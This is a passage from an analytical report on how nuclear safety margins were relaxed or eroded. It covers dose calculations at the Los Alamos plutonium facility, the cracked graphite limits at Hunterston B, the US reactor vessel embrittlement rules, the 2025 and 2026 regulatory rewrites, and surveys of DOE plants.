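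For the leak path factor, the analysts used records of fires after earthquakes in Alaska and California to argue that only a few rooms would burn, then simulated the fires and the movement of smoke. The worst simulation gave 17.6 per cent, which they rounded up to 18. This simulation included burning rooms and rooms where plutonium had only spilled, but the analysts applied 18 per cent to the fire and 5 per cent to the spill. According to DNFSB, using 18 per cent for both would raise the total dose by about 80 per cent. The staff also objected that the simulations relied on plasterboard walls that nobody had qualified to survive the earthquake, and left out movable plastic shielding that could burn.

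The government's reply of 5 November 2012 (NNSA, 2012) defended the analysis as reasonably conservative but accepted that it needed improvement, and attached a technical rebuttal from the contractor. The analysts had assumed that all the plutonium on the floor would be exposed to fire, although they expected only four rooms to burn. They had also assumed that fires would release heat 1.5 times as fast as expected and that the exit doors would stand open for the first five minutes. They had ignored a neighbouring building that would block some of the wind. A new calculation indicated that the interior walls would survive the earthquake, and the contractor argued that the leak would be smaller if the walls fell.

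The contractor had a weaker answer on the spill. It had kept the 5 per cent from the 2008 analysis so that readers could compare the two analyses directly, and it pointed out that 5 per cent was within the range of its simulations. It conceded that 18 per cent would raise the dose, and formally declared a potential inadequacy in the safety analysis. It declared another because the analysts had not considered a fire in the basement. But it also argued that the dose would have been much the same with a leak path factor of 8.6 per cent for both the spill and the fire, which came from a simulation with the plutonium in its usual places. The Board's figures support this. They imply that the spill contributed about 7 rem and the fire about 16, and that at 8.6 per cent the total would be about 20 rem. The 23 rem was therefore a believable estimate of the dose, but it was not consistently based on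 the worst case.

On the four questions about erosion, the contractor did well on disclosure and reasons, because it recorded both the new values and its grounds for them. The evidence supports the lower material limits and some, though perhaps not all, of the reduction in the leak path factor for the fire. Comparability with an earlier document, however, is not evidence of how much of a spill escapes. The respirable fraction of 0.1 may turn out to be right, but in 2012 the contractor had no adequate evidence for it, and the earlier analysts had used the cautious value. That part of the fall in dose meets the definition of unjustified erosion. On the total effect, the contractor answered the Board with a long list of conservatisms but did not calculate whether together they outweighed the errors.

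The disputed part of the reduction was much smaller than the part the Board accepted. If the right figure was a little over 100 rem, the dose had actually fallen by a factor of nearly twenty since 2008, and a further factor of more than four was in dispute. That smaller factor determined whether the plant met the guideline. The contractor maintained that a higher figure would not have led it to choose any new safety-class controls, because it had already chosen them. But the Board's staff had already written that 100 rem or more would compel additional controls.

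### The case for firm criteria and Sullivan's objection

The accident dose calculated in the 2008 analysis was a hundred times the guideline, but NNSA's senior managers maintained that the analysis still met all requirements. The Board asked the department whether a plant had to meet the guideline. The department answered in June 2010 that its standard provided an approach and guidance, not a prescriptive list of requirements. In October 2010 the Board unanimously issued Recommendation 2010-1, accusing the department of having chosen "to drift away from the principles that underlay the rule".

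The Board argued that if the guideline is only guidance, safety depends on the manager who approves the analysis, and that the 2008 approval had shown that managers do not always attach adequate conditions. It asked the department to make its standard a legal requirement by changing the rule itself, which would be harder to reinterpret later. It also asked the department to specify acceptable methods and input values, and to draw up a formal plan for every plant above 25 rem. The Board wanted anyone who accepted a risk above the guideline to be senior enough to control the money for upgrades.

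The department rejected part of the recommendation in 2011 but revised its standard, and in September 2016 the Board voted three to two to close the matter. Sean Sullivan, who voted to close it, wrote in a statement included in DNFSB's *Recommendation 2010-1 Closure Letter* (2016) that he now doubted the demand for rigid criteria had significantly improved safety. "We focused on the numbers," he wrote, "and they have responded by changing their numbers." Contractors usually met the guideline, he said, but in some cases they had done so by revising their inputs without improving the plant.

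His example was Los Alamos, where the calculated dose by then was 24.23 rem. He credited NNSA with many real improvements, but there was still no assurance that the building would survive its design-basis earthquake, and even if it did, the sprinklers might not. He also asked why a plant that was not making any pits needed such a high limit on its plutonium. He thought that arguing over input values distracted everyone from practical steps such as lowering that limit. He expected even rigid rules to leave room for manipulating the inputs, because analysts lack the data to set most of them precisely.

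Sullivan had seen these disputes from the inside, and the respirable fraction fits his description well. But a dose just below 25 rem is weaker evidence than it looks, because an operator that sets its plutonium limit at the most the guideline allows will always report such a dose, even if every input is sound. The plant's history also counts against part of his argument. The comparison with 25 rem made the 2,000 rem of 2008 a scandal and led the Board to issue Recommendation 2009-2, which Sullivan himself credits with prompting improvements to the building.

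Jessie Roberson and Daniel Santos voted against closing Recommendation 2010-1. Roberson argued that the Board should judge the department's actions against the concerns in the original recommendation. She wrote that the justification in the proposed closure letter left out some issues because the Secretary had not accepted every part of the recommendation, even though he had committed to addressing the Board's concerns by other means. Santos gave no reason. Neither answered Sullivan's point about changing the numbers.

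### What 24.2 rem left out

By 2019 the calculated dose had barely changed. DNFSB's *Safety Basis for the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2019) describes an omission that the Board's staff found when they reviewed the analysis again. The contractor had assumed that the earthquake would spill the powder and that fire would then heat it, but not that anything heavy would fall on it. About three quarters of the gloveboxes either failed their earthquake criteria or had never been analyzed. A falling object knocks more powder into the air than a spill or a fire does, and when the staff added this effect, the calculated dose rose from 24.2 rem to 77 rem.

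The contractor objected that nothing in the building could fall on all of the spilled powder, and that the powder in the impact tests flowed more freely than plutonium oxide. Both objections are reasonable, because the staff had assumed that falling equipment would strike all the powder that the spill had not already made airborne. But with a margin of less than 1 rem, even a small fraction of the staff's increase would have put the dose above the guideline.

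The staff also examined how quickly plutonium-238 passes from the lungs into the blood. The faster class of material gives almost three times the dose of the slower one. The contractor used the slower class for powder heated above 800 °C, citing an experiment in which dogs inhaled the material. It read the results as showing that half the plutonium was still in the lungs after 400 days. The Board's staff plotted the same results and got 134 days, which belongs in the faster class. The contractor had disclosed a reason for its choice, but the experiment it cited appears to contradict that choice, and it had not recorded how it arrived at 400 days.

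In 2019, however, NNSA approved a cut in the first-floor material limit from the equivalent of 2,600 kilograms of plutonium to 1,800, to compensate for weaknesses in the sprinklers and ventilation. The contractor had not yet used the new limit to claim a lower dose. With that limit, the staff's calculation that included falling equipment gave a dose of 32 rem.

The physical upgrades had meanwhile fallen years behind.

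| Upgrade | Completion date planned in 2011 | Completion date planned in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire barriers between laboratories | 2015 | 2021 |
| Sprinklers able to survive the earthquake | 2013 | 2024 |
| Active confinement ventilation | 2020 | 2025 |
| Separate water main for the sprinklers | 2022 | 2026 |

The leak path factor also remained contentious. In November 2019 the Board published a technical report on it, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Leak Path Factor Methodology* (2019). The contractor had rounded its calculated leak path factors up to leave a margin, but the size of the margin varied widely. NNSA's *DNFSB Tech Report-44, May 25, 2022, and August 16, 2019, Staff Reports* (2022), which sets the laboratory's answers beside the Board's criticisms, repeats the finding that the margin ranged from a factor of 1.03 to 4.17. The laboratory answered that a new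 method would replace the old one.

### The ventilation that NNSA decided not to build

The department had always presented the leak path calculation as an interim measure. The calculation is simple if the fans and filters can survive an earthquake, because air then flows in through any gaps and leaves only through the filters. Otherwise, analysts have to work out how smoke would drift through a damaged building. In its 2010 plan for carrying out Recommendation 2009-2, the department committed to a safety-class system. It thought upgrading all of the plant's ventilation would be prohibitively expensive but that upgrading one part might be enough. It repeated the commitment to the Board in 2020.

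In March 2022 NNSA's administrator wrote to the Board that NNSA would no longer pursue a safety-class system. According to DNFSB (2025), which reproduces the letter, such a system would have needed upgrades "far in excess" of those NNSA had planned. The laboratory would instead replace parts of the existing system as they became obsolete, and the analysis would still rely on the building itself as the barrier.

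NNSA disclosed this decision and attributed it to the amount of work involved, which has no bearing on how much plutonium would escape. The decision removed the main justification for tolerating an uncertain calculation, which was that a better barrier was on its way, though it left the working equipment and the calculated dose unchanged. The department had been planning the upgrade for more than a decade, and in the meantime the plant had operated on the basis of the interim analysis. The Board reviewed the leak path work that August and pressed NNSA to make it conservative and to protect its most important assumptions (DNFSB, 2022).

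NNSA has also openly accepted some doses above the guideline. The plant is due to receive large shipments of plutonium-238 from Idaho. For some earthquake accidents, the analysis gave very high doses that the plant's safety-class controls could not reduce. In March 2024 the department's headquarters formally accepted the risk and required closer checks on combustible material during this work. The neighbours are no better protected than if an analyst had adjusted the inputs to give 24 rem, but a named senior official made the decision and others can challenge it.

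### The 2024 draft: 257 rem to about 7

In April 2024 the contractor submitted a new draft of the documented safety analysis, the first for this plant under the department's 2014 standard. The calculated dose from the earthquake and fire was 257 rem without controls and about 7 rem with them, the latter less than a third of the previous figure. The main change was that the analysts counted the sprinklers as a safety-class control. The laboratory had strengthened the system and tested its pipes, and the analysts calculated that water would cool the fire, weakening the flow of hot air that pushes plutonium out of the building. The leak path factors for the first floor fell to between 1.6 and 6.7 per cent.

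Going by the Board's 2012 figures, the spill contributed about 7 rem at a leak path factor of 5 per cent and the fire about 16 rem at 18 per cent, so the 2011 analysis would have given about 230 rem with no confinement. The unconfined dose in the 2024 draft is slightly higher. Many inputs changed in between, so the similarity may be partly coincidental, but it suggests that most of the fall from 24 rem to 7 is due to the new calculation of how much material escapes. In 2011 the analysts estimated that the building and its controls cut the dose tenfold, and by 2024 the estimate was nearly fortyfold.

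The Board's staff published their review of the draft in August 2025. They made five criticisms, and the laboratory answered most of them.

The staff's broadest concern was the reliance on the building instead of active ventilation. For each type of accident, the analysts calculate the leak for a single arrangement of open doors, standing walls and toppled gloveboxes, but nobody can know in advance what the building will look like after an earthquake. When the staff suggested arrangements that might be worse, the laboratory ran further calculations and concluded that its original choice was more cautious than any of them. The staff accepted this for the cases they had discussed, but thought that others could give a larger leak.

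The staff also found that the plant had no binding limit on the amount of furniture, paper and equipment that could burn. The analysts had used what engineers recorded while walking through the rooms. The laboratory answered that the sprinklers would still work as calculated with three times as much fuel. The staff thought such an important assumption needed a formal safety requirement to protect it, especially since they had repeatedly seen combustible rubbish left where it was not allowed.

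Another concern was the laboratory's assumption that sprinklers would rapidly shrink a fire. Safety analysts normally assume only that sprinklers stop a fire from growing. The laboratory's assumption required almost all the water to absorb heat, with no allowance for water that misses the flames or collects on the floor. The laboratory replied that the system met a standard for buildings with far more to burn. DNFSB called for a better technical basis for the assumption and suggested using the laboratory's own calculations for a reduced water flow to work out the leak path factor.

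A fourth criticism was about the computer models. The analysts had tested the model that predicts wind around the building by simulating air flow past a plain cube and comparing the result with experiments. In places the simulation was off by up to about 10 per cent. The model's output feeds into other models, and the laboratory had not calculated how errors might grow from one to the next. Its analysts agreed that they could improve how one model passes its results to another.

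Finally, the staff disputed some of the release fractions. For plutonium in solution, the analysts had used a value for liquid that heats up without boiling. They had used the value for boiling liquid, which is 67 times higher, for an ordinary fire in the same plant. They argued that an earthquake would spill the liquid before the fire reached it. The staff answered that a cautious analyst should assume some of it stays in its container and boils. For material that both spills and burns, the draft also counted only the larger of the two releases. The laboratory said that no experiment had combined the two, but under another of the department's standards, analysts should add such releases.

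Despite these problems, the staff concluded that the overall safety strategy includes an adequate set of controls. That conclusion is compatible with their criticisms because, at 7 rem, the errors would have to multiply the dose by about 3.5 for it to reach the guideline, whereas in 2019 an error of 4 per cent would have been enough. But the staff did not publish a corrected dose, as they had in 2012 and 2019, so it is unclear how much of that margin the five problems would use up. Until the laboratory finishes separating the water supply, the sprinklers also depend on workers going outside after an earthquake to close valves by hand, so that broken pipes in other buildings do not drain the system.

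The 2024 step therefore combines a plant improvement with a less cautious assumption. The stronger pipes justify counting on the sprinklers to some extent, and the laboratory has disclosed its method and reasons, but the evidence does not yet support the full reduction. The Board was more critical than its staff. It wrote in its covering letter of October 2025 that the analysis relies on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified and are sometimes non-conservative". The analysis was still a draft at that point, and NNSA's local office had adopted almost half of the staff's comments for the contractor to resolve before approval. The Board asked the department for a briefing on safety improvements within twelve months and then annually until the laboratory completes its list of upgrades.

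## Nuclear limits and rules that were relaxed

At Los Alamos, the 25 rem guideline did not change while the calculated dose rose and fell. Elsewhere, operators and regulators have raised the limit itself, often when an ageing plant was about to exceed it. A higher limit can be justified if the people who set the old one knew less. But the company that needs the new limit usually also produces the evidence for it, so it matters a lot who checks that evidence.

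### The cracked bricks at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland owned by EDF, has two reactors, numbered 3 and 4. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes each core as about 3,000 graphite bricks, 825 mm high, locked together by keys and slots. Radiation shrinks the graphite over the years, and late in a reactor's life the bricks start to crack at the slots.

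Operators shut the reactor down by lowering control rods into channels in the graphite. The main danger is that an earthquake could shift cracked bricks far enough to distort a channel and stop a rod. Cracked bricks can also shed debris that blocks the gas cooling the fuel. Twelve of the 81 rods are flexible enough to enter a more distorted channel and can shut the reactor down without the others, and a nitrogen system can then keep it shut down. EDF counted the flexible rods and the nitrogen system only as a backup. Its safety case had to show that every rod would go in after an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years.

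The safety case originally had two limits on the number of cracked bricks in a reactor. The operational allowance was the most a reactor was allowed to have in service. The damage tolerance level was higher, and EDF claimed to have shown that the core would still function with that many cracked bricks.

| Safety case | Operational allowance | Damage tolerance level | Bricks with two or more cracks allowed within that level | Forecast at end of operating period |
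|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in March 2018 | 350 | 700 | 350 | Not given |
| 2019, Reactor 4 | 700 | 1,331 | 400 | Below Reactor 3's existing level |
| 2020, both reactors | None | 1,331 | 300 | 781 (Reactor 3), 767 (Reactor 4) |
| 2021, both reactors | None | 1,900 | 600 | 947 (Reactor 3), 929 (Reactor 4) |

The forecasts are upper estimates that EDF was 99.9 per cent confident the reactors would not exceed. The number of cracked bricks that EDF claimed the core could tolerate nearly tripled in about three years.

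### The allowance doubles

Before inspecting Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF set out in writing what each possible result would mean, including that more than 13 newly cracked bricks in the sampled channels would require a new safety case. The inspection found 25, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019). Fourteen had cracked in the way EDF expected. Cracks opening in neighbouring bricks had forced the other eleven apart, which EDF's forecasts had not allowed for. The estimated total of cracked bricks in the core exceeded 350, and the reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

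The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, reported that neither EDF nor ONR would at first say how many new cracks there were. When the total became known, ONR told BBC News that the safety case showed "a significant margin beyond this limit" (*Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor*).

For Reactor 4, which was about nine months younger, EDF proposed doubling the allowance to 700 and raising the damage tolerance level to 1,331. It reached 1,331 by assuming a crack in every brick in five layers of the central core and in a fifth of the bricks in the next layer. EDF then had to show by calculation that a core in that state would survive the earthquake.

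ONR had already asked for a better calculation. EDF's old method simulated the whole earthquake three times, removing some of the overloaded keys between runs. During each run, keys that should already have broken kept holding the core together. The new method removed each key as soon as it was overloaded, which was more realistic and gave a worse result. EDF measures the bending of a control rod channel on a scale where 1 is the acceptable limit, and some simulations exceeded 1 with only 5 or 10 per cent of the bricks cracked.

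EDF argued that these results were not physically possible. The simulated shock ran along a line of symmetry, so keys on opposite sides of a brick broke at almost the same moment. Natural variations in real graphite would prevent this. When EDF put those variations into the model, the problem disappeared. ONR accepted the argument but concluded that the failure of only a few keys could distort a channel unpredictably.

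EDF then added about 200 bricks with two cracks each, and the worst result was 1.54. This time EDF argued that the simulated shaking was far too severe, rather than trying to show that the result was unphysical. It revised its model of the concrete vessel that transmits the ground's motion to the core. With the same earthquake and comparable cracking, the result fell to 0.22. ONR observed that EDF could now demonstrate tolerance of an earthquake only with the revised model.

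A company that rechecks only the results it dislikes behaves this way, so the quality of the checking matters. ONR assigned a civil engineer to examine the vessel model separately, and the engineer recommended that the graphite inspector also consider less favourable properties for the concrete and foundations. The graphite inspector also found a gap in the evidence. EDF claimed that the core could tolerate 200 bricks with cracks more than 12 mm wide, but none of its calculations with the revised model included any such bricks. EDF ran ten more calculations with cracks 18 mm wide, and a critical key failed in one. ONR accepted the higher limits but noted that it could no longer base them on the absence of such failures.

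Some of the evidence came from physical tests. The model predicted that channels would bend by up to 10 mm in normal operation. In test rigs, control rods had coped with bends of 20 to 30 mm in channels of a similar shape and about 15 mm in the most complex shape tested. But nobody could test the strength of the keys in the reactor itself, and no organisation outside EDF had a comparable model of the whole core.

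ONR also consulted outside statisticians and a committee of graphite experts. EDF had assumed that an intact brick would never split straight into three or more pieces. Inspectors had photographed one brick that had no cracks in 2017 and, a year later, had two full-height cracks and three more forming. The committee thought a direct split into three or more pieces was very unlikely but advised that a probability of zero was "not demonstrably conservative". EDF tested more pessimistic assumptions, and the forecasts stayed below the new allowance. ONR allowed Reactor 4 to run for four months, during which it was not expected to become as cracked as Reactor 3 already was.

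### The allowance disappears

In 2020 EDF asked to restart Reactor 3 and run it for six months, and it dropped the operational allowance. It forecast 781 cracked bricks by the end of that period, more than even the doubled allowance. ONR called the old allowance arbitrary and said that removing it did not weaken the safety case, because a substantial margin remained below 1,331.

This is a fair answer in engineering terms. A brick with one narrow crack behaves much like an intact one, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Agreement to EC 367341* (2020) shows that 585 of the 767 cracked bricks forecast for Reactor 4 would have a single crack less than 6 mm wide. The new case also lowered the limit for the bricks that matter most, those with two or more cracks, from 400 to 300. But the allowance of 350, which had kept Reactor 3 shut in 2018, was simple enough for an outsider to check. A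 six-month time limit followed by an inspection replaced it. This still controls the risk but leaves more to the judgement of EDF and the regulator at each restart.

Several corrections in the same safety case made the results less favourable to EDF. The company found that its model had not correctly represented how the building would rock in an earthquake, and that the keys on the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. It also adopted the less favourable building properties. Many more keys now failed in the simulation, and EDF had to consider whether more bricks would crack during the earthquake. It estimated that up to 100 more bricks would have two or more cracks. With the 49 it had already forecast, the total was about 150, half the limit.

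Unlike earlier safety cases, this one did not show any tolerance beyond the damage tolerance level. The graphite inspector thought the estimate of 100 was too high, but wrote that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability" and that EDF would have to give up some conservatism to run the reactor for longer. ONR therefore asked EDF to identify the main conservatisms and uncertainties in any later case and to quantify their combined effect. Regulators' documents rarely address the combined effect so directly.

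EDF submitted its final case in 2021 and raised the limit to 1,900. The *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists three changes to the analysis: a new estimate of the ground's motion, friction between the bricks, and a more realistic model of a brick in several pieces. EDF had shown that the older model of these bricks exaggerated the distortion, so replacing it removed a known conservatism. The ground motion estimate, which was made for Hinkley Point in England, was less well supported. ONR found that EDF's argument that it also covered Hunterston fell short of good practice, though the inspector accepted the overall judgement.

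ONR then closed its request for the combined effect. EDF had supplied details of the main conservatisms, which satisfied the inspector, but the passage closing the request gives no combined figure. EDF had also replaced the term "damage tolerance level" with three new terms. ONR said the approach was unchanged, but anyone tracing the limit from 700 to 1,900 has to know that its name changed.

Later inspections supported the forecasts. In October 2018, EDF's revised model gave 24 as the most likely number of cracked bricks in a sample of Reactor 4's channels, and inspectors found 18. By April 2021, no inspection had found a brick in three or more pieces. EDF asked for only about six more months of operation, and it began permanently removing the fuel in January 2022.

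### What the critics said

The Ferret's *Safety fears as Hunterston's cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble* reported that ONR published five technical assessments of Reactor 4 after it had allowed the restart, so outsiders could check the reasoning but not influence the decision. One of the assessments revealed for the first time that bricks in both reactors were shedding pieces.

EDF's case was weakest on debris. The Ferret's *Cracks in Hunterston nuclear reactor predicted to rise to 1,000* reported that inspectors had found 58 pieces of debris by October 2019. It also quoted ONR's description of EDF's estimate of where debris might travel as "inherently subjective". ONR dealt with that uncertainty by assuming that a partial blockage of the fuel's cooling could happen once in 10,000 years, so EDF had to show that the reactor could withstand one. The critics were right that the estimate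 was uncertain, but they mostly learned this from ONR, which had allowed for it.

Their complaint about openness is stronger at Torness, another EDF station in Scotland with cracked graphite. In a June 2024 assessment, ONR found shortfalls in EDF's forecasts and said they raised a question about whether the company could predict the core's future state. It judged the risks tolerable and let the reactor run. The Ferret reported that ONR had redacted most of the assessment's 35 pages, citing national security. The nuclear consultant Peter Roche argued that a design difference could make cracking worse at Torness than at Hunterston, but readers of the redacted report had little way to judge whether he was right.

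### Embrittled reactor vessels in the United States

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, a thick steel vessel holds the core, and neutrons make the steel brittle over the years. If an accident sends cold water into a hot vessel that is still under pressure, the inner surface shrinks suddenly, and a flaw in the steel could grow into a crack through the wall. Engineers call this pressurized thermal shock.

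Reactor vessel steel is brittle when cold and tough when warm. Radiation raises the temperature at which it changes from one to the other, so a higher transition temperature means a more brittle vessel. The eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (10 CFR 50.61) sets the screening limit for this temperature at 270 °F (132 °C) for plates, forgings and welds that run along the vessel, and 300 °F (149 °C) for welds that run around it. An operator that expects to exceed the limit has to reduce the radiation reaching the vessel or justify further operation by other means.

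In January 2010 the NRC added a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.61a. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2010) that several vessels were approaching the limits and that others would probably exceed them once the NRC had extended their licences. It also said that new research had found the risk to be much lower than earlier estimates, which made the old limits "unnecessarily conservative".

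For three American plants, analysts estimated how often various failures would suddenly cool the vessel, calculated the temperature and pressure inside it in each case, and then simulated many vessels with flaws of random size and position to see how often a crack went through the wall. Much of the reduction in estimated risk came from better knowledge of the flaws. The earlier analysis had placed them on the inner surface, where the shock is worst, but when researchers cut up welds from vessels that had never entered service, they found nearly all of the flaws buried inside the steel. The new analysis also accounted for how radiation varies around the vessel and what operators would do to stop the cooling.

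The eCFR's *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* gives the resulting limits for walls up to 9.5 inches thick, which are 269 °F for welds along the vessel, 356 °F for plates and 312 °F for welds around it. The 269 °F weld limit is looser than the old 270 °F limit, even though it is one degree lower. Under 50.61, the operator adds a margin for uncertainty, often more than 50 °F for a weld, before comparing the result with the limit. Under 50.61a, the operator adds no margin because the researchers had already included the uncertainty when they derived the limit.

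The NRC tightened its standard for acceptable risk at the same time. The old limits corresponded to about five cracks through the vessel wall per million years of operation, and the new limits to one. More brittle steel could meet the stricter standard because the estimated risk had fallen so far. To use 50.61a, an operator must scan its vessel for flaws, check that they are no worse than the study assumed, and compare the embrittlement measured in samples of its own steel with the predicted values.

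Those checks matter because an operator estimates the embrittlement with a formula. A petition described in a 2025 Federal Register notice challenges how 50.61 and the NRC's guidance calculate radiation's effect on the steel. An error in that calculation would affect how a vessel compares with the old rule's limits, whether or not those limits are sound. Both rules were still in force in July 2026.

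### The charge that regulators kept giving way

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of ageing American reactors, based on records and interviews. Its main claim, carried in CBS News' *U.S. nuke regulators weaken safety rules*, was that the NRC had worked with the industry to keep old plants within the standards by repeatedly weakening the standards or failing to enforce them. Its examples included leaking valves, and ProPublica noted that the NRC allowed these up to 20 times the original leakage. Democracy Now! connected the series to the previous year's vessel rule and reported that three senators had called for a congressional investigation.

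The NRC disagreed. According to Donn and Pritchard (2011), it said it "only endorses changes when they maintain acceptable levels of public safety", and that such changes can include stricter requirements.

The AP and the NRC were partly arguing about different things. The AP showed that limits had moved in a direction that suited ageing plants. The NRC answered that safety remained acceptable, which can be true even if every plant has less margin than before. The vessel rule fits both accounts, since the NRC eased it as plants approached the limit but had a serious study to support the change. Raising a valve limit twentyfold could be equally sound if the original figure reflected good workmanship and had little to do with the dose from a leak. It could also be a concession to plants with worn valves. Neither a list of relaxed limits nor a general assurance from the regulator is enough to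 tell which explanation is right. That takes evidence about each change, and evaluating the AP's broader warning about the number of changes also requires an assessment of their combined effect.

### The rules rewritten in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It directed the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due within 18 months, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also directed the NRC to reconsider two long-standing principles of radiation protection: the assumption that every dose, however small, adds proportionately to the risk of cancer, and the conclusion that operators should therefore keep doses as low as reasonably achievable even when they are within the legal limits.

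The order argues that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the economic and geopolitical consequences, and that other energy sources also carry risks, such as pollution. It adds that very few reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. These considerations are relevant when a government decides how much risk to accept, but they are not evidence that accidents are less likely or less harmful than the NRC thought. The order also calls the assumption about small radiation doses scientifically flawed, which is a claim about evidence, but many radiation scientists and advisory bodies still support that assumption as a basis for protection.

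The NRC proposed its rewrite in July 2026. It must publish a proposed rule, give its reasons and consider public comments before it can finish, so nobody can yet say how much caution the final text will remove. The order's deadline is November 2026. The order also told the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts that provides independent review, to the minimum the law requires.

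In January 2026 NPR reported that the Department of Energy had rewritten its internal safety orders for a programme of experimental reactors built by private companies. The department, which had set a goal of at least three reactors in operation by 4 July 2026, had shared the new orders with the companies but had not made them public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of them and found that they were about a third as long as the old ones, with more than 750 pages removed. The new orders cut security requirements, weakened protection of groundwater, dropped the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, and raised the dose a worker could receive before the department had to open an accident investigation. The department told NPR that removing unnecessary regulation would encourage innovation without endangering safety.

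Raising the dose at which an investigation is opened relaxed a limit, and in its general assurance the department did not explain why the new figure is right. Shortening the document did not necessarily make it less cautious, since some of the deleted pages may have been duplication.

### How the changes compare

| Change | Disclosure | Evidence for the new limit | Review by others |
|---|---|---|---|
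| Hunterston B, 2019 to 2021 | Detailed reports, some only after the decision | Inspections, test rigs and revised models; no published total effect | Regulator, outside statisticians and graphite experts |
| Vessel limits, 2010 | Public rule with reasons | Probabilistic study and examination of real welds | Public comment; checks on each vessel |
| NRC rewrite, 2025 onwards | Executive order and proposed rules published | Mostly arguments about the cost of caution | Public comment; reduced role for outside experts |
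| Department of Energy orders | Not public when NPR reported them | General assurance only | None that the department made public |

The change to the vessel rule looks most like learning. It rests on a fact about steel that other laboratories can test, and an operator whose vessel does not fit the study cannot use the new limits. The Hunterston change also mostly reflects learning, but EDF began looking for unnecessary pessimism after bad results and under commercial pressure. ONR records that EDF's argument in 2019 included the income lost by keeping Reactor 4 shut. The outcome is credible because ONR's inspectors kept finding gaps and EDF reported errors that counted against it. The decision to drop the operational allowance is harder to defend, because the reactor's condition had already exceeded the allowance before anyone called the number arbitrary.

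The NRC has publicly justified its rewrite, so people who weigh energy supply against remote risks differently can dispute its reasons. The Department of Energy had published neither its revised orders nor the reasons for them when they took effect. Some of the changes may be sound, but outsiders could not tell which ones were and which reduced conservatism without justification.

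## Surveys and comparison exercises across many nuclear and chemical plants

Los Alamos and Hunterston are well documented because inspectors were already worried about them, which makes them poor guides to how common loss of conservatism is. Reviews that cover many plants or many analysts are more useful, and safety specialists have carried them out at American nuclear weapons sites, British fuel depots and a European ammonia store. These reviews found many weak assumptions, but it is harder to tell whether those assumptions had weakened over time.

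### Four plants out of about sixty

In November 2014 the Department of Energy issued DOE-STD-3009-2014, a new standard for writing documented safety analyses. It separates requirements from recommendations more clearly than the 1994 version did. It also requires contractors to calculate the dose to a co-located worker, someone at another job on the same site, whom analysts typically place 100 metres away. They must also show by an engineering evaluation that existing safety equipment can do what the analysis assumes.

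Ten years later, Connery (2024), who chaired the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, sent the Secretary of Energy a staff survey of twelve sites. Of about 60 existing higher-hazard plants with long-term missions, four had approved analyses that met the new standard. The survey listed plans for ten more, but three of the planned approval dates had already passed. Even if every plan succeeds, fewer than a quarter of the plants will have switched to the new standard.

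The department's policy allowed this. The department concluded that an existing plant should adopt the standard if its dose with controls exceeded 25 rem or if it was undergoing a major modification. It encouraged other plants to adopt it over five to ten years but did not require them even to evaluate whether they should. In its reply to the survey, the Department of Energy (2025) wrote that it had prepared the standard to capture improvements in "format and content". The Board's staff thought applying the standard could reveal a need for new safety controls.

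The clearest example comes from Idaho National Laboratory, one of three sites with no near-term plans to switch to the 2014 standard. In April 2018, methane built up in four drums of radioactive waste and blew off the lids, spreading radioactive material inside the building while nobody was there. When the Board's staff later reviewed the safety analysis for part of the same complex, they found it assumed that a co-located worker would leave within 15 minutes of a drum fire. The analysts had called this conservative because they expected the worker to leave sooner. The 2014 standard does not support any such assumption in the calculation that determines which controls a plant needs. If a fire produced a steady plume for two hours, a worker who stayed would inhale eight times as much as one who left after 15 minutes.

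The Idaho analysts had not removed any conservatism. In one respect they had exceeded the older standard, which did not require a dose estimate for co-located workers. Their analysis fell behind because it stayed the same when the standard changed. This is not unjustified erosion, but the workers may still be missing a safeguard.

In January 2022, operators at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina accidentally released tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, through a stack, and some of it came back into the building through the ventilation intake. The safety analysis used another old assumption, median weather, to estimate doses to workers. The contractor concluded that the analysis was still adequate because the weather that day had been worse than the median. That reasoning would let the contractor exclude the weather on half of all days. The 2014 standard does not let an analyst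 dismiss an operating accident as implausible if it has already happened.

Only one of the survey's examples clearly involves a reduction over time. At Hanford, in Washington State, the department had told the Board that it would protect an evaporator's control valves against fire and install a switch to empty the vessel automatically in an earthquake. By 2022 it considered the fire protection impractical or too expensive. It also no longer thought the switch necessary. Newer studies predicted weaker earthquakes, so it expected operators to survive in the control room and empty the vessel by hand. The earthquake studies are relevant, but the Board objected that the department had not justified relying on people instead of an automatic device.

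These examples show that the age of an analysis can matter, but not how often it does. The staff chose cases in which the new standard might improve safety, and did not estimate how many of the remaining plants would need new controls. The new standard also does not always lead to a higher calculated dose. At Los Alamos, the first draft analysis written under it gave a lower dose with controls than the previous analysis.

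### Weaknesses present from the start

Some weak assumptions date from a plant's first modern analysis. In 2002 contractors were submitting large numbers of documented safety analyses to comply with a new federal rule. In a letter that September, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that several contractors and local Department of Energy offices might be misapplying the department's standard. The Board's staff had found inputs less severe than the worst the plant could produce, analyses that relied on operators to notice and stop an accident, and analyses that relied on equipment that had not been qualified to work during an accident.

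The last two faults matter most in the calculation of the dose without controls, where the analyst is not supposed to count on anything not shown to be reliable. Suppose an accident would give 60 rem at the fence, but the analyst assumes that an operator closes a valve in time and so reports 6 rem. Because 6 rem is far below the 25 rem guideline, the contractor concludes that the accident needs no safety-class control. The operator's action then gets no special protection, even though the conclusion depends on it.

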